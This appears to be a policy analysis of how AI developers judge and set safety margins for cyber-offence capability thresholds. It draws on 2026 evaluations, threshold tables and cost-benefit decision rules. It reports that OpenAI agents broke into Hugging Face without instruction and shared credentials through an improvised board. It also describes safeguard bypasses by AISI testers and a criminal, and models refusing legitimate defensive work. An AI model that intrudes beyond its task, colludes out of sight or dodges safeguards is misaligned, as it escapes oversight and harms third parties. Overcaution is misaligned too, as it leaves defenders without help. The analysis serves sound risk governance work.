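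The Hugging Face attack comes much closer to the whole-attack condition. Nobody told the agents to attack the company. They worked out for themselves that it might host material useful for their test tasks, so they had even less direction than the condition allows. The published wording of the threshold does not settle the remaining question of whether Hugging Face was a hardened target. The agents got in partly with login credentials that users had left exposed on the internet, which suggests an easier route than "hardened" implies, but they also had to exploit flaws in the company's own infrastructure.

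The intrusion therefore does not clearly contradict the rule-out for Sol, but the rule-out now depends heavily on what "hardened" means and how the two models divided the work. The prototype raises a harder question, because OpenAI's framework requires Critical safeguards during development even for models it never releases. OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release the prototype and deactivated it after the incident.

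The incident also weakened the elicitation link. Agents in separate test runs shared tools, credentials and findings through a message board they had improvised, so one run could start from another's discoveries. VulnLMP also had many parallel lines of investigation, but OpenAI had planned for those. A developer now has to consider whether a large group of cooperating agents can do what a single run cannot.

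The template also has a gap here, because every risk model in it begins with a human threat actor and the July incident had none. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues called autonomous attacks speculative but suggested extending the template if they became a more pressing concern. The incident also illustrates their worry that monitoring may be too slow. OpenAI noticed suspicious activity on 19 July and connected it to Hugging Face the next day, about a week after the intrusion had ended.

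In August OpenAI released an updated version of Sol and again treated it as High in cybersecurity.

### A failure that supports the rule-out

Contrary evidence came in December. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), Sol failed every run of Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range, while GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed. These results bear directly on the whole-attack condition because the range is a hardened network with no planted route and the models received only an objective.

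Astra's successes make Sol's failures more informative because they show that the test could be passed. The range had no human defenders, so Astra's results are weaker evidence about real companies. Sol failed even without that opposition, which strengthens the case that it lacks the ability.

Sol's failure is still limited evidence of inability. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the newest model succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. If Sol also had 12 attempts and failed them all, its true success rate in that setup could still be as high as 22%. The test also covers only one network, which is a small sample of hardened targets.

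Neither the July intrusion nor the December range result contradicts the wording of Critical as applied to Sol. The two are also compatible with each other, since Sol may be unable to break into a well-protected network alone but able to help other agents break into a less protected one. The December result makes the original judgement look more likely to have been right. The July intrusion matters more for the next model, because it showed that OpenAI's argument had left out a way for models to succeed.

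### When inability arguments run out

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rely on inability and that later ones could not, because models would eventually cross dangerous thresholds. In cyber, this has happened gradually, as models solved one proxy test after another. After Sol's CTF score, OpenAI could argue inability only from harder tests such as VulnLMP, and within two months it had judged that Astra met the Critical threshold. A developer can replace solved tests with harder ones for a while. But once the tests are as hard as the attack, solving them is evidence of the danger, and the developer has to argue that safeguards will prevent the harm.

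OpenAI's case for releasing Astra relies on safeguards in this way. OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber restrictions, compared with 59% for Sol. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts at that 91.5% refusal rate, the chance of at least one getting past the refusals would be 59%. This is not the chance of a successful attack, because refusals are only one layer of protection and a long attack would have to get past the safeguards many times.

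A safeguards argument also depends on failed tests, in this case failed attempts to get around the safeguards, and it is convincing only if real attackers would not do better. AISI found general methods of bypassing Sol's cyber safeguards in every round of testing that OpenAI describes, often within hours. OpenAI worked to block the reported methods before launch, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. AISI's testers knew more about the safeguards than an outside attacker would, so their successes are weaker evidence of what attackers could do, although failures would have been more reassuring for the same reason.

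AISI points out that even an argument based on safeguards against misuse has to show that the system is not capable enough to cause harm intentionally. The July agents broke into another company's systems without a human attacker, although they were not trying to cause harm as far as OpenAI could tell. A developer that blocks malicious users therefore still needs either evidence that its model could not do the same or controls that would stop it.

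## Setting a safety margin below the threshold

OpenAI ruled out Critical capability in Sol, then judged within two months that Astra had it. When the next model can arrive that soon, developers have little time to prepare safeguards even if they are right that today's model is below a threshold. If they are wrong, they may not find out until after release. Developers can allow for both problems by acting before the measured result reaches the level they consider dangerous. The result that triggers action is the alert threshold, and the safety margin is the distance between it and the dangerous level.

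A margin is particularly useful to a tester who doubts that failed tests can ever establish a ceiling. Suppose the danger begins when a model can reliably complete hacking tasks that take an expert 40 hours, and a test puts the current model at 10 hours. The tester can estimate how high the true figure could plausibly be by the next test, and act now if that estimate is 40 hours or more. They don't have to claim that nobody could get the model to complete tasks longer than 10 hours.

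### What the margin has to cover

The true figure could be higher because of elicitation gains that the testers missed, progress before the next test, or error in the measurement.

Missed elicitation gains can be very large. A developer that tests with AISI's cap of 2.5 million tokens needs at least a sevenfold margin just to cover the gain AISI estimates from raising the cap to 50 million. AISI also finds that recent models benefit disproportionately from higher token limits, so a margin based on older models may be too small.

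Progress before the next test includes both new releases and further training of the same model, as with the newer version of Mythos Preview.

Measurement error is hard to avoid on long tasks because the suite AISI uses for these estimates has only six that take eight hours or more. If those six happen to be unusually hard for models, the estimated length of task that models can complete will be too short. The task times are uncertain too, because AISI has timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and relies on expert guesses for the rest.

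A safety margin can't correct for a test that measures the wrong skill. If the threshold concerns attacks on defended networks but the test consists of cryptography puzzles, acting at half the dangerous score is no safer than acting at the full score, because nobody knows what either score implies about the ability to attack networks.

### Google DeepMind's alert threshold

Google sets alert thresholds "marginally earlier" than its capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. An alert means that a model may reach a critical level before the company's next full assessment. Google can base an alert on test results, expert judgement and other information, so the alert threshold need not be a single score.

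Google does a full assessment before it first releases a new frontier model outside the company. It does another for a later version if the model has improved enough to undermine the original reasons for accepting the risk. The framework sets no fixed interval between assessments, but Google may test more often or move the alert if progress becomes too fast for its "safety buffer".

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a model that reached the cyber alert threshold but, in the company's judgement, not the critical level. The evidence came from two sets of CTF challenges.

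The first set has 50 challenges, 12 of them hard, and each tests a single step of an attack, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Gemini 3 Pro had 75 attempts at each challenge and needed only one success for credit. It solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Some of that gain may come from better elicitation, since Gemini 3 Pro had more tools and a higher step limit. Google DeepMind acknowledges that this makes the comparison unfair, but it chose to measure the newest model accurately rather than keep the tests identical, which is the right choice for setting a margin.

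On two of the 11 challenges it solved, the model found an unintended shortcut. Experts read the transcripts and concluded that the shortcuts made the challenges only slightly easier and that the model could probably have solved them as intended, so Google DeepMind counted both. Without those two, the score would have been 9 out of 12. The choice probably didn't affect the alert, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had already reached an alert threshold for the same critical level. Counting doubtful successes still makes sense, since a mistake would probably lead to an unnecessary assessment.

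The second set has 13 harder challenges, each simulating a whole attack with several stages. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of them end to end, and Google DeepMind took this preliminary result as confirmation that the model was below the critical level.

This is weaker evidence than it sounds. If the 13 challenges were a random sample of similar ones, failing them all would still be compatible with solving 21% of the rest. More importantly, the critical level concerns how much a model helps attackers, and Google DeepMind itself believes that partial automation can reduce the resources an attack needs. A model that completed three stages out of four would still score zero on this set, so the zero alone shows only that Gemini 3 Pro couldn't complete any of the challenges in full. External testers also found that the model struggled with hard tasks, which supports the company's judgement.

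Google DeepMind's alert threshold allows for progress between assessments. The company also builds a second margin into its judgement of whether a model has reached the critical level, because the limits of its tests and threat analysis could make that judgement wrong. If it cannot rule out that a model has reached the level, it says so and applies protections accordingly. It did this at first with Gemini 2.5 Deep Think for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, but further analysis convinced it that the model was below the level.

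The cyber alert continued after Gemini 3 Pro. ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, an entry in an archive of technology companies' policies, records that the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro also has a disclosure about it.

### Anthropic's earlier retesting rule

A developer can also retest after a fixed amount of change, which limits how much progress the margin must cover. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment once a model had at least four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. Effective compute counts better training methods as well as more computation, so doubling both the computation and the efficiency of training quadruples it.

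The first trigger catches a large jump that arrives early, and the second catches gains from better tools and prompts when a model's training has barely changed. But a fourfold rise in compute has no fixed effect on hacking ability, so the developer still has to estimate how much more capable a model could become within one step and set the alert at least that far below the danger level.

The rule is now history as far as cyber is concerned, because Anthropic's 2026 policy has no cyber threshold for a retest to check.

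### The European rule on safety margins

The Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explicitly requires developers to apply a safety margin when they decide whether a model's risk is acceptable. They must first define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. The Code is voluntary, but developers can use it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

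The margin has to be appropriate to the risk, and the developer has to consider:

- changes in the sources of risk, such as capability gains after the assessment
- weaknesses in the assessment, such as under-elicitation or a poor record of accuracy in similar assessments
- weaknesses in the safeguards, which people may get around or switch off

A separate provision requires developers to elicit capabilities with at least state-of-the-art methods that minimise under-elicitation and match what likely misusers could do, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). The institute's examples are adjusting computing budgets, tools and agent software. A developer therefore shouldn't test with a weak setup and rely on a wide margin to make up for it, because the margin is for the gains that remain after a serious attempt at elicitation.

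Basing the margin on the accuracy of past estimates is a good idea because it replaces some of the guesswork. Suppose a developer compares its pre-release results for five earlier models with the best results published for those models within six months of release. If outsiders typically doubled the length of task that a model could complete, a factor of 2 is a reasonable starting point for the next margin. The comparison would still miss the results of attackers who keep their methods secret.

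The Code handles later capability gains partly through repeated checks. Developers run lighter tests at trigger points, which they can define by elapsed time, training compute, the computing budget when the model is used, or new tools. A developer must also update its report to the AI Office, the Commission's body for overseeing these models, at least every six months for each of its most capable models on the market. Exceptions include cases where the model's capabilities have not changed or the developer will release a more capable model within a month. Further training, extra tools or a larger computing budget can require an earlier update.

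The report must describe the margin and the foreseeable conditions under which the developer's reasons for accepting the risk would no longer hold. For instance, a developer might state that its case depends on nobody getting more than twice its own result, which would give the AI Office a specific claim to check.

The chapter gives no formula or minimum size for the margin, so developers could defend very different margins as "appropriate". A single number for every risk would make little sense, since progress in biology and in hacking may happen at different speeds. But without at least a standard way of calculating the margin, the AI Office will find it hard to tell whether a developer chose its margin carefully or for convenience.

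### A worked margin

The calculation below is an illustration. It uses AISI's estimates of progress, but the 40-hour danger level and the allowance for elicitation are invented.

AISI measures progress by the length of tasks, measured in human expert time, that a model completes 80% of the time with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. In November 2025, it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, based on models since late 2024. Leaving out any single model gave an estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI calculated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then went well beyond the 4.7-month trend, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

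If capability doubles every D months and the next test is t months away, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) in the meantime. With a further factor e for elicitation gains that the testers missed, the alert belongs at

alert = danger level / (e × 2^(t/D)).

If the task length a model can handle doubles every 4.7 months and the next test is six months away, it will grow by a factor of 2^(6/4.7), or about 2.4, before that test. Allowing another factor of 2 for elicitation gives a total of about 4.8, so the alert should be set at about 21% of the dangerous task length. If the danger begins at 40 hours, the developer should act when the measured task length reaches 8.3 hours.

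| Doubling time | Growth in six months | Alert as a share of the danger level | Alert if the danger begins at 40 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 1.7 times | 30% | 11.9 hours |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 2.4 times | 21% | 8.3 hours |
| 3 months (invented, in case progress is faster) | 4 times | 12.5% | 5.0 hours |

Using an outdated doubling time can make the safety margin too small to last until the next test. Suppose a developer relied on the 8-month figure and measured a model at just under 11.9 hours, too low to trigger the alert. If capability was really doubling every 4.7 months, and better elicitation could double the result, models would reach the danger level after about three and a half months, two and a half months before the next test.

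Even a correct doubling time describes average progress, and capability rises in jumps as new models are released. A developer that sets its margin by the average should expect progress to exceed the margin fairly often. A simple way to allow for this is to assume a faster rate than the best estimate, as in the last row.

The other inputs matter at least as much. If the developer tested at 2.5 million tokens and allowed for the full sevenfold gain that AISI found at higher budgets, the alert would fall to 2.4 hours. It would be much better to test at a high budget. Testing every three months instead of six would raise the alert from 8.3 to 12.8 hours. But t should also include the time needed to prepare safeguards. If that takes three months after the next test, t rises from six months to nine and the alert falls from 8.3 to 5.3 hours.

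The formula leaves out measurement error. The developer can account for it by comparing the top of the measured range with the alert level. If a test gives a best estimate of 6 hours and a 95% interval of 4 to 10 hours, the alert goes off because 10 is above the alert level of 8.3.

A large margin also makes testing more practical. AISI's longest task takes 12 hours, so its suite could not show directly whether a model had reached 40 hours, but it could give some evidence of whether it had reached 8.3. The estimate would still be rough because the suite has so few tasks of that length.

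These percentages apply to task length, not to CTF scores. A model that solves 21% of a suite does not have a fifth of the ability of one that solves the whole suite, and scores can rise quickly once a model can do tasks of medium difficulty, as OpenAI's did, going from 27% to 76% in three months. To set a margin for a CTF suite, the tester has to estimate how long each task takes a human expert, then work out what length of task the model can complete.

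The calculation also casts doubt on Google's phrase "marginally earlier". At AISI's February rate, allowing for six months of progress would put the alert at 41% of the danger level, before any allowance for elicitation. An alert just below the critical level would be early enough only if Google tested very often or progress were much slower.

### Alerts that go off for every model

One objection to a wide margin is that every new model will trigger the alert. The alert then wouldn't help staff tell a worrying model from an ordinary one, and they may start to treat it as a formality. Google's cyber alert shows how this could happen, since Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and Gemini 3 Pro all reached it.

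A margin this wide normally produces repeated alerts, though. In the worked example, the measured length would take almost 11 months to rise from 8.3 hours to 40 if it kept doubling every 4.7 months. A developer that released a leading model every three months would trigger the alert three or four times in that period, even if the margin was exactly right.

Whether that is a problem depends on what the alert requires. If it blocked each release, a wide margin would hold back models that were still below the threshold, and developers would have a strong reason to narrow it. But an alert can require a closer assessment instead. The Frontier Model Forum describes its members' frameworks as setting the point at which a model may need "further assessments and/or enhanced safeguards", which allows an assessment alone. When a model reaches one of Google's alerts, the company assesses how close the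 model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. Most plans centre on safeguards. Google DeepMind kept protections in place for Gemini 3 Pro as a precaution but still released the model.

This reply is convincing only if the closer assessment could change the decision. The assessment should use harder tasks, better elicitation or different testers, because repeating the test that set off the alert would add little. Google DeepMind met this condition with Gemini 3 Pro by using its harder set of challenges, although it scored only complete attacks, which limited what it could learn.

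Google's framework also allows the company to move the alert closer to the critical level if the risk remains acceptable and the model is still far from that level. This keeps the alert informative, but a company that moved it after every model would eventually have no margin left. Under the formula, a developer has reason to raise the alert when one of the inputs changes, but not merely because its latest model has passed it. In the example, the alert can rise from 8.3 to 11 hours if better testing cuts the likely elicitation gain from a factor of 2 to 1.5.

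## Weighing underestimation against overestimation

No safety margin rules out the chance that a model is over the threshold. In the earlier example, the model that failed its test suite still had a 7.3% chance of being over it. Whether a developer can ignore that chance depends on how much harm would come from underestimating the model's capability and how much from overestimating it.

### A rule for deciding

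Let p be the probability that the model is over the threshold. C_over is the cost of needless safeguards, and C_under is the extra harm if a model that needed safeguards goes without them. Imposing safeguards has an expected error cost of (1 − p) × C_over, and omitting them has one of p × C_under. The developer should therefore treat the threshold as crossed when

p × C_under > (1 − p) × C_over,

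which rearranges to

p > C_over / (C_over + C_under).

The cut-off depends only on how much worse it is to underestimate than to overestimate. If underestimating is 50 times as bad, the cut-off is 1/51, or about 2%. The model at 7.3% is above that, so the developer should treat it as over the threshold. If underestimating is only 5 times as bad, the cut-off is 1/6, or about 17%, and the same model counts as below the threshold. The decision for this model changes when underestimating is about 12.7 times as bad as overestimating.

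Safeguards get in the way of legitimate users even when the model really is dangerous. C_under should therefore be the harm that the safeguards prevent minus the harm they do to those users. If the result is negative, the safeguards aren't worth imposing, however likely the model is to be dangerous.

### What people disagree about

The 7.3% came from two other inputs, a 20% chance before testing that the model was over the threshold and a 30% chance that a model over it would fail the suite. Changing them also changes the decision.

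| Chance before testing | Chance that a capable model fails | Chance after a failure | Decision at 5 to 1 | Decision at 50 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 7.3% | Below | Over |
| 20% | 5% | 1.3% | Below | Below |
| 50% | 30% | 24% | Over | Over |
| 50% | 5% | 5% | Below | Over |

Two people who weigh underestimation against overestimation differently make the same decision in the second and third rows, where the evidence is strong enough to settle it. In the other two rows, they make opposite decisions even though they agree on every probability.

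The cost ratio is usually the hardest input to settle. Evaluators can reduce the chance of a miss with better elicitation, and results from earlier models help them estimate the starting probability, but the harm from a missed model depends on attacks that may never happen. Jackson, Raman and colleagues note in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) that the developer xAI defines a catastrophic event as one causing over 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Suppose needless safeguards would cost $20 million. If a missed model were certain to lead to one $1 billion attack, the ratio would be 50 to 1. If it had a 10% chance of doing so, the ratio would be 5 to 1. Two evaluators who disagreed about that chance could not easily settle which of them was right.

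### The cost of missing a dangerous model

Real attacks give some idea of what C_under includes. Jackson and colleagues summarise two campaigns that Anthropic uncovered in 2025. In the first, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and demand ransoms of up to $500,000. In the second, a Chinese state-sponsored group spied on government agencies and technology companies, and AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work.

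These campaigns show that attackers do use commercial models, but they don't measure the cost of a mistaken threshold judgement. The criminal gave the AI a cover story, which suggests that the model already had some safeguards to get around. Even if all 17 ransom demands had been for the maximum, they would have totalled $8.5 million, much less than the sums in the example above. Anyone who puts C_under at $1 billion is therefore relying on a forecast of worse attacks.

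The harm from underestimating a model also depends on how long the mistake lasts. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can add safeguards or withdraw it once the danger becomes clear, but it cannot recall copies of published weights. Suppose a dangerous model causes the same harm each month, and the developer would notice after 3 months if the model were hosted, while a published model would stay useful to attackers for 24 months. Publishing then multiplies C_under by eight. A ratio of 5 to 1 becomes 40 to 1, and the cut-off falls from 17% to 2.4%. On those numbers, the developer could offer the 7.3% model through its own service without extra safeguards but should not publish the weights.

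C_over also rises in that case, though probably by less. Users can train the safeguards out of a published model, so treating a model as over the threshold may mean not publishing it at all.

### The cost of restricting a safe model

The most direct harm from overestimating capability is that defenders lose help. They often need to describe attacks in the same words attackers use, and a model may refuse both. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured refusals in 2,390 conversations from a US college competition in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. The models refused 12.2% of the requests, all of which were legitimate. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

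| Defensive task | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Models refused prompts that said the work was authorised more often than other prompts (21.8% compared with 11.6%). When the researchers removed these statements, the refusal rate on the same tasks fell to 13.7%, so the statements seem to have caused many of the refusals. The researchers suggest that models had learned to associate claims of authorisation with attempts to trick them.

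The figures count vague answers as refusals, and they come from models released in 2024, so they are not current rates. OpenAI first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. The figures therefore reflect refusals of defenders' requests that result from ordinary safety training, but C_over should include only the refusals that threshold safeguards add. If those safeguards raised the refusal rate from 12% to 20%, only the increase of 8 percentage points would count.

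Safeguards also hindered defenders during a live incident. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) recounts that the company first tried to analyse the July intrusion with leading commercial models. The analysis required submitting real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked those requests. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with published weights. The intruder had taken more than 17,000 actions, according to SC Media, so manual analysis would have been slow. Hugging Face says that with AI it finished in hours what would usually take days, so the refusals probably did not delay it for long. A company with no experience of running open models could have lost much more time.

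Refusal rates also understate the harm to defenders. Claude Fable 5 passes cybersecurity questions to an older model, according to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, so a defender may get a weaker answer without seeing a refusal.

OpenAI says its extra checks on Astra can slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work. They may also interrupt long-running agents or tasks not directly related to cybersecurity. Users of ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex may be able to review a paused action and continue, but for customers who connect their own software to the model, the task stops. OpenAI expected the checks to disrupt more legitimate work at launch than it ultimately intends. It doesn't report how often these disruptions happen, a figure needed to estimate C_over.

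Overestimating a model's capability can also cause delays. OpenAI held back parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. It later judged that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, but a developer that wrongly suspected a model of meeting it could lose the same amount of time.

The rule itself produces repeated false alarms, which may also make people stop believing warnings. With a cut-off of 2%, about 98 in 100 models just above it would be below the threshold. If the developer called each of them dangerous, its warnings would soon lose credibility. It can avoid much of this by saying that it could not rule the capability out, as OpenAI first did with Astra.

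### Precaution and its critics

The main argument for precaution is that overestimation is easier to undo than underestimation. A developer can lift needless safeguards within days, but nobody can undo a destructive attack on a power company. The two errors also affect different people. Overestimation reduces the developer's sales and annoys its customers, whereas an attack mostly harms third parties. Jackson and colleagues observe that the public does not choose to run these risks and that public opinion is slow to change safety standards. A developer that counts only its own losses will therefore give too little weight to underestimation.

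This is also a reason for someone else to check the ratio. John Strand, who owns a security company, wants outside oversight. He said in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns* that AI companies had warned others about the need for safeguards but had not acted themselves.

Other security professionals think the restrictions do more harm than good. Bianco (2026), in *The safety penalty*, published by Cisco's threat research group Talos, argues that attackers can avoid them by choosing an open model that rarely refuses, or by removing the safety training from one. He accepts that the restrictions were reasonable when commercial models were far ahead, but thinks open models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning, so defenders put up with refusals for little benefit. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant quoted by CNA, similarly warns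 of an "asymmetric disadvantage" for defenders.

If these critics are right about open models, C_under is smaller than it looks. Suppose safeguards stop attackers from using one model, but those attackers do 80% as much damage with another. The safeguards prevent only a fifth of the harm, so a ratio of 50 to 1 falls to 10 to 1. The cut-off rises from 2% to 9%, and the model at 7.3% no longer counts as over the threshold.

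However, the quality of open models affects how much refusals hinder both attackers and defenders. If open models are nearly as good as commercial ones, defenders can switch to them too, as Hugging Face did, and refusals hinder them less. If open models are much worse, refusals hinder defenders more, but attackers also lose capability when they switch. The critics therefore can't use the same gap in quality to argue both that attackers lose nothing and that defenders lose a great deal.

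Their case is stronger if it rests on how hard it is for defenders to switch models. An attacker can set up an open model in advance, while a defender may not discover that a commercial model will refuse until an attack is under way. Many companies also lack the staff to run a model themselves. Hugging Face advises having a suitable model tested and ready before an incident, which would reduce C_over without any change by the developer.

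The July intrusion is good evidence of the cost to defenders, but it does not show that attackers can do equally well with open models. The intruders were OpenAI's own agents, running with some safeguards off. The attackers in both 2025 campaigns used Anthropic's models. Open models have improved since then, so attackers may now choose them, but a developer should look for evidence of this before reducing C_under.

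Some critics go further and claim that restrictions help attackers overall, even when a model is highly capable. If they are right, C_under is negative. This is an objection to the safeguards themselves, so reading CTF scores more accurately would not resolve it.

### Vetted access and other graduated measures

A developer can reduce the harm from overestimating a model's hacking capability by restricting the model for most people while giving vetted defenders fuller access. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, proposed this after the July intrusion as an alternative to removing the safeguards. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program and OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber already work this way. *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a news report from the Ukrainian outlet InternetUA, says that OpenAI lets verified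 users search for vulnerabilities, analyse malware and test fixes. Riskier work, such as developing exploits under controlled conditions, requires further approval.

Suppose vetted access restored four fifths of the defensive work that safeguards would otherwise prevent. C_over would fall to a fifth of its original value, and a ratio of 5 to 1 would become 25 to 1. The cut-off would drop from 17% to 3.8%, so the model at 7.3% would count as over the threshold. The two people who put the ratio at 5 to 1 and 50 to 1 would then reach the same decision, even if they still disagreed about the harm. If some attackers got through the checks and caused a tenth of the harm the safeguards were meant to prevent, the cut-off would rise only to 4.3%.

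These benefits depend on the right people getting access in time. The Frontier Model Forum warns that small organisations may lack the resources to pass strict checks, that people can fake credentials, and that a genuine security company may employ someone dishonest. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted access programme only after the intrusion, too late to help with the first analysis. InternetUA reports that verified users complain of getting a full answer to a request one day and a refusal of the same request the next. The results from Campbell and colleagues suggest that the developer should attach permission to the account, because a model may treat a claim of permission in the prompt as a trick.

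A developer can also apply the decision rule to each safeguard separately. In this invented example, each safeguard is added to the ones above it, and costs are in arbitrary units.

| Added measure | Extra cost if the model is below the threshold | Extra harm prevented if it is over | Cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor accounts for misuse | 1 | 30 | 3.2% |
| Limit advanced hacking work to vetted users | 2 | 40 | 4.8% |
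| Withhold the model completely | 20 | 30 | 40% |

At 7.3%, the developer should adopt the first two measures and release the model. OpenAI's plan for Astra had a similar structure. On 1 September 2026, before the release, OpenAI said it would make the model available with safeguards, initially limit advanced security work to a small group of testers, and expand that access later. It would refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considered higher risk.

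### A proposal to calculate the probabilities

The rule needs a value for p, and the examples so far have used invented values. Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, propose estimating such risks with Bayesian networks. They object that current thresholds divide models into risky and safe without giving probabilities.

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables connected by arrows. Each variable, or node, has a set of possible states, such as "low" and "high". An arrow from one node to another means the state of the first affects the probabilities of the second. The modeller gives starting probabilities to nodes with no incoming arrows and specifies how every other node's probabilities depend on the nodes that feed into it. When there is new evidence about one node, software updates the probabilities of the rest.

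Jackson and colleagues work through an example of phishing, in which an attacker sends deceptive messages to steal information or gain access. Their network links variables such as the AI's command of language and the quality of email filters to whether an employee opens a malicious email. They describe what evidence could inform each variable but do not publish a risk estimate.

A smaller version shows how the calculation would work. It uses two click rates that Jackson and colleagues cite from earlier research: 54% for messages from an automated AI system, which matched human experts, and 12% for traditional phishing. The other numbers are invented. Suppose 10% of phishing messages are expert-quality without the AI model and 60% are with it, and filters let through 40% of expert-quality messages and 20% of ordinary ones.

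- Without the model, the chance that a message gets a click is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.54 + 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.12, or 4.3%.
- With the model, it is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.54 + 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.12, or 13.9%.
- With the model and a filter that lets through only 20% of expert messages, it is 7.4%.

As the third line shows, the method lets an analyst change one input and see how much it matters, which helps to locate a disagreement. A network could also stop an analyst from treating two CTF failures with the same poor tools as independent evidence, because a node for tool quality could feed into both results.

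Much of the input would still come from expert judgement. Where data are scarce, Jackson and colleagues suggest treating an expert's estimate as if it came from a set of imaginary cases, with more cases for a more confident expert. For example, an estimate of 30% with the weight of 20 cases counts as 6 successes in 20. If ten real cases then produce one success, the combined estimate is 7 in 30, or 23%. If the expert's estimate had the weight of 200 cases instead, the combined estimate would be 29%. An overconfident expert's estimate could therefore outweigh the evidence for a long time.

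Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that they have built only small "toy" networks, that experts often disagree about the threats, and that industry reports may exaggerate a danger to sell products. They also acknowledge that validation is difficult because no dataset shows when AI cyber risks became intolerable. Most importantly for CTFs, they find no standard method for turning evaluation results into probabilities. The phishing case doesn't provide one, because finding a flag in a program is weak evidence of whether an employee will click on a link.

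The proposal is still worth pursuing because it would make developers write down their assumptions, but it would not settle how to weigh underestimation against overestimation. Jackson and colleagues themselves say that which risks are intolerable is a question for society rather than statistics.

### When to test more

A developer that is unsure can often run another test before deciding. This is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision and the expected benefit outweighs the effort and delay.

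Suppose 820 models have failed the first suite, and 60 of them are over the threshold. If underestimating a model is 50 times as bad as overestimating it, deciding now means imposing safeguards on all 820, including the 760 that don't need them. Suppose also that a second test, built by another team to avoid the first one's weaknesses, would miss 5% of the capable models and wrongly pass 5% of the others.

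| Result of the second test | Over the threshold | Below the threshold | Decision at 50 to 1 | Cost, in units of C_over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 57 | 38 | Impose safeguards | 38 |
| Fail | 3 | 722 | Omit them | 3 × 50 = 150 |

The second test cuts the total cost from 760 to 188, saving about 0.7 per model, so it is worth running if testing a model costs less than 70% of what needless safeguards on it would cost. At 5 to 1, the developer would omit safeguards from all 820 models without the test, and running it would save about 0.3 per model.

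A weak second test could be useless. If it missed 60% of capable models, a model that failed both tests would still have a 4.7% chance of being over the threshold. That is above the 2% cut-off at 50 to 1, so the developer would impose safeguards whatever the result.

Each week of testing adds to the possible harm if the model is already available without safeguards, and to the losses from overestimating its capability if the developer has restricted it. Those losses are usually easier to reverse than the harm, so when p is above the cut-off, the developer should impose the safeguards first and test while they are in place.

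OpenAI did roughly this with Astra. On 7 August 2026, when it could not rule out Critical capability, it paused internal work that did not meet its stronger security requirements, Infosecurity Magazine reports. It kept testing, and by 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold. The extra tests were worth running because a different result might have let OpenAI relax its controls.

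## How OpenAI and Anthropic have read their own scores

Before Astra, OpenAI had also been unable to rule out a cyber threshold for GPT-5.3-Codex. It treated that model as High in February 2026 for this reason, although the model did no better on CTFs than one OpenAI had placed below High two months earlier. OpenAI's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with its models, contain enough detail to work out what else changed.

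| Date | Model | OpenAI's judgement on cyber | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Below High | Fell short on at least one test |
| November 2025 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Below High | CTF and CVE-Bench scores too low |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2-Codex | Below High | Not consistent enough |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Treated as High | Passed all three tests, so High could not be ruled out |
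| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | High, below Critical | No complete critical exploit |
| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Critical not ruled out | Preliminary tests and expert assessments |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Critical | Working attacks on hardened software, with other tests |

### Three tests for one threshold

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) explains how the company chose its tests for High. OpenAI looked at past cyber incidents that caused severe harm and concluded that each had required three skills: finding advanced exploits, automating an attack from start to finish, and working consistently enough to cause damage at scale or avoid discovery. It picked a test for each skill and kept the same three through February.

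| Test | What earns credit | What OpenAI says the test leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Professional-level CTFs | Any success in 12 attempts | Planning and running a whole campaign in a messy real setting |
| CVE-Bench | Success on a single attempt, on average | Flaws outside web applications, such as those in operating systems |
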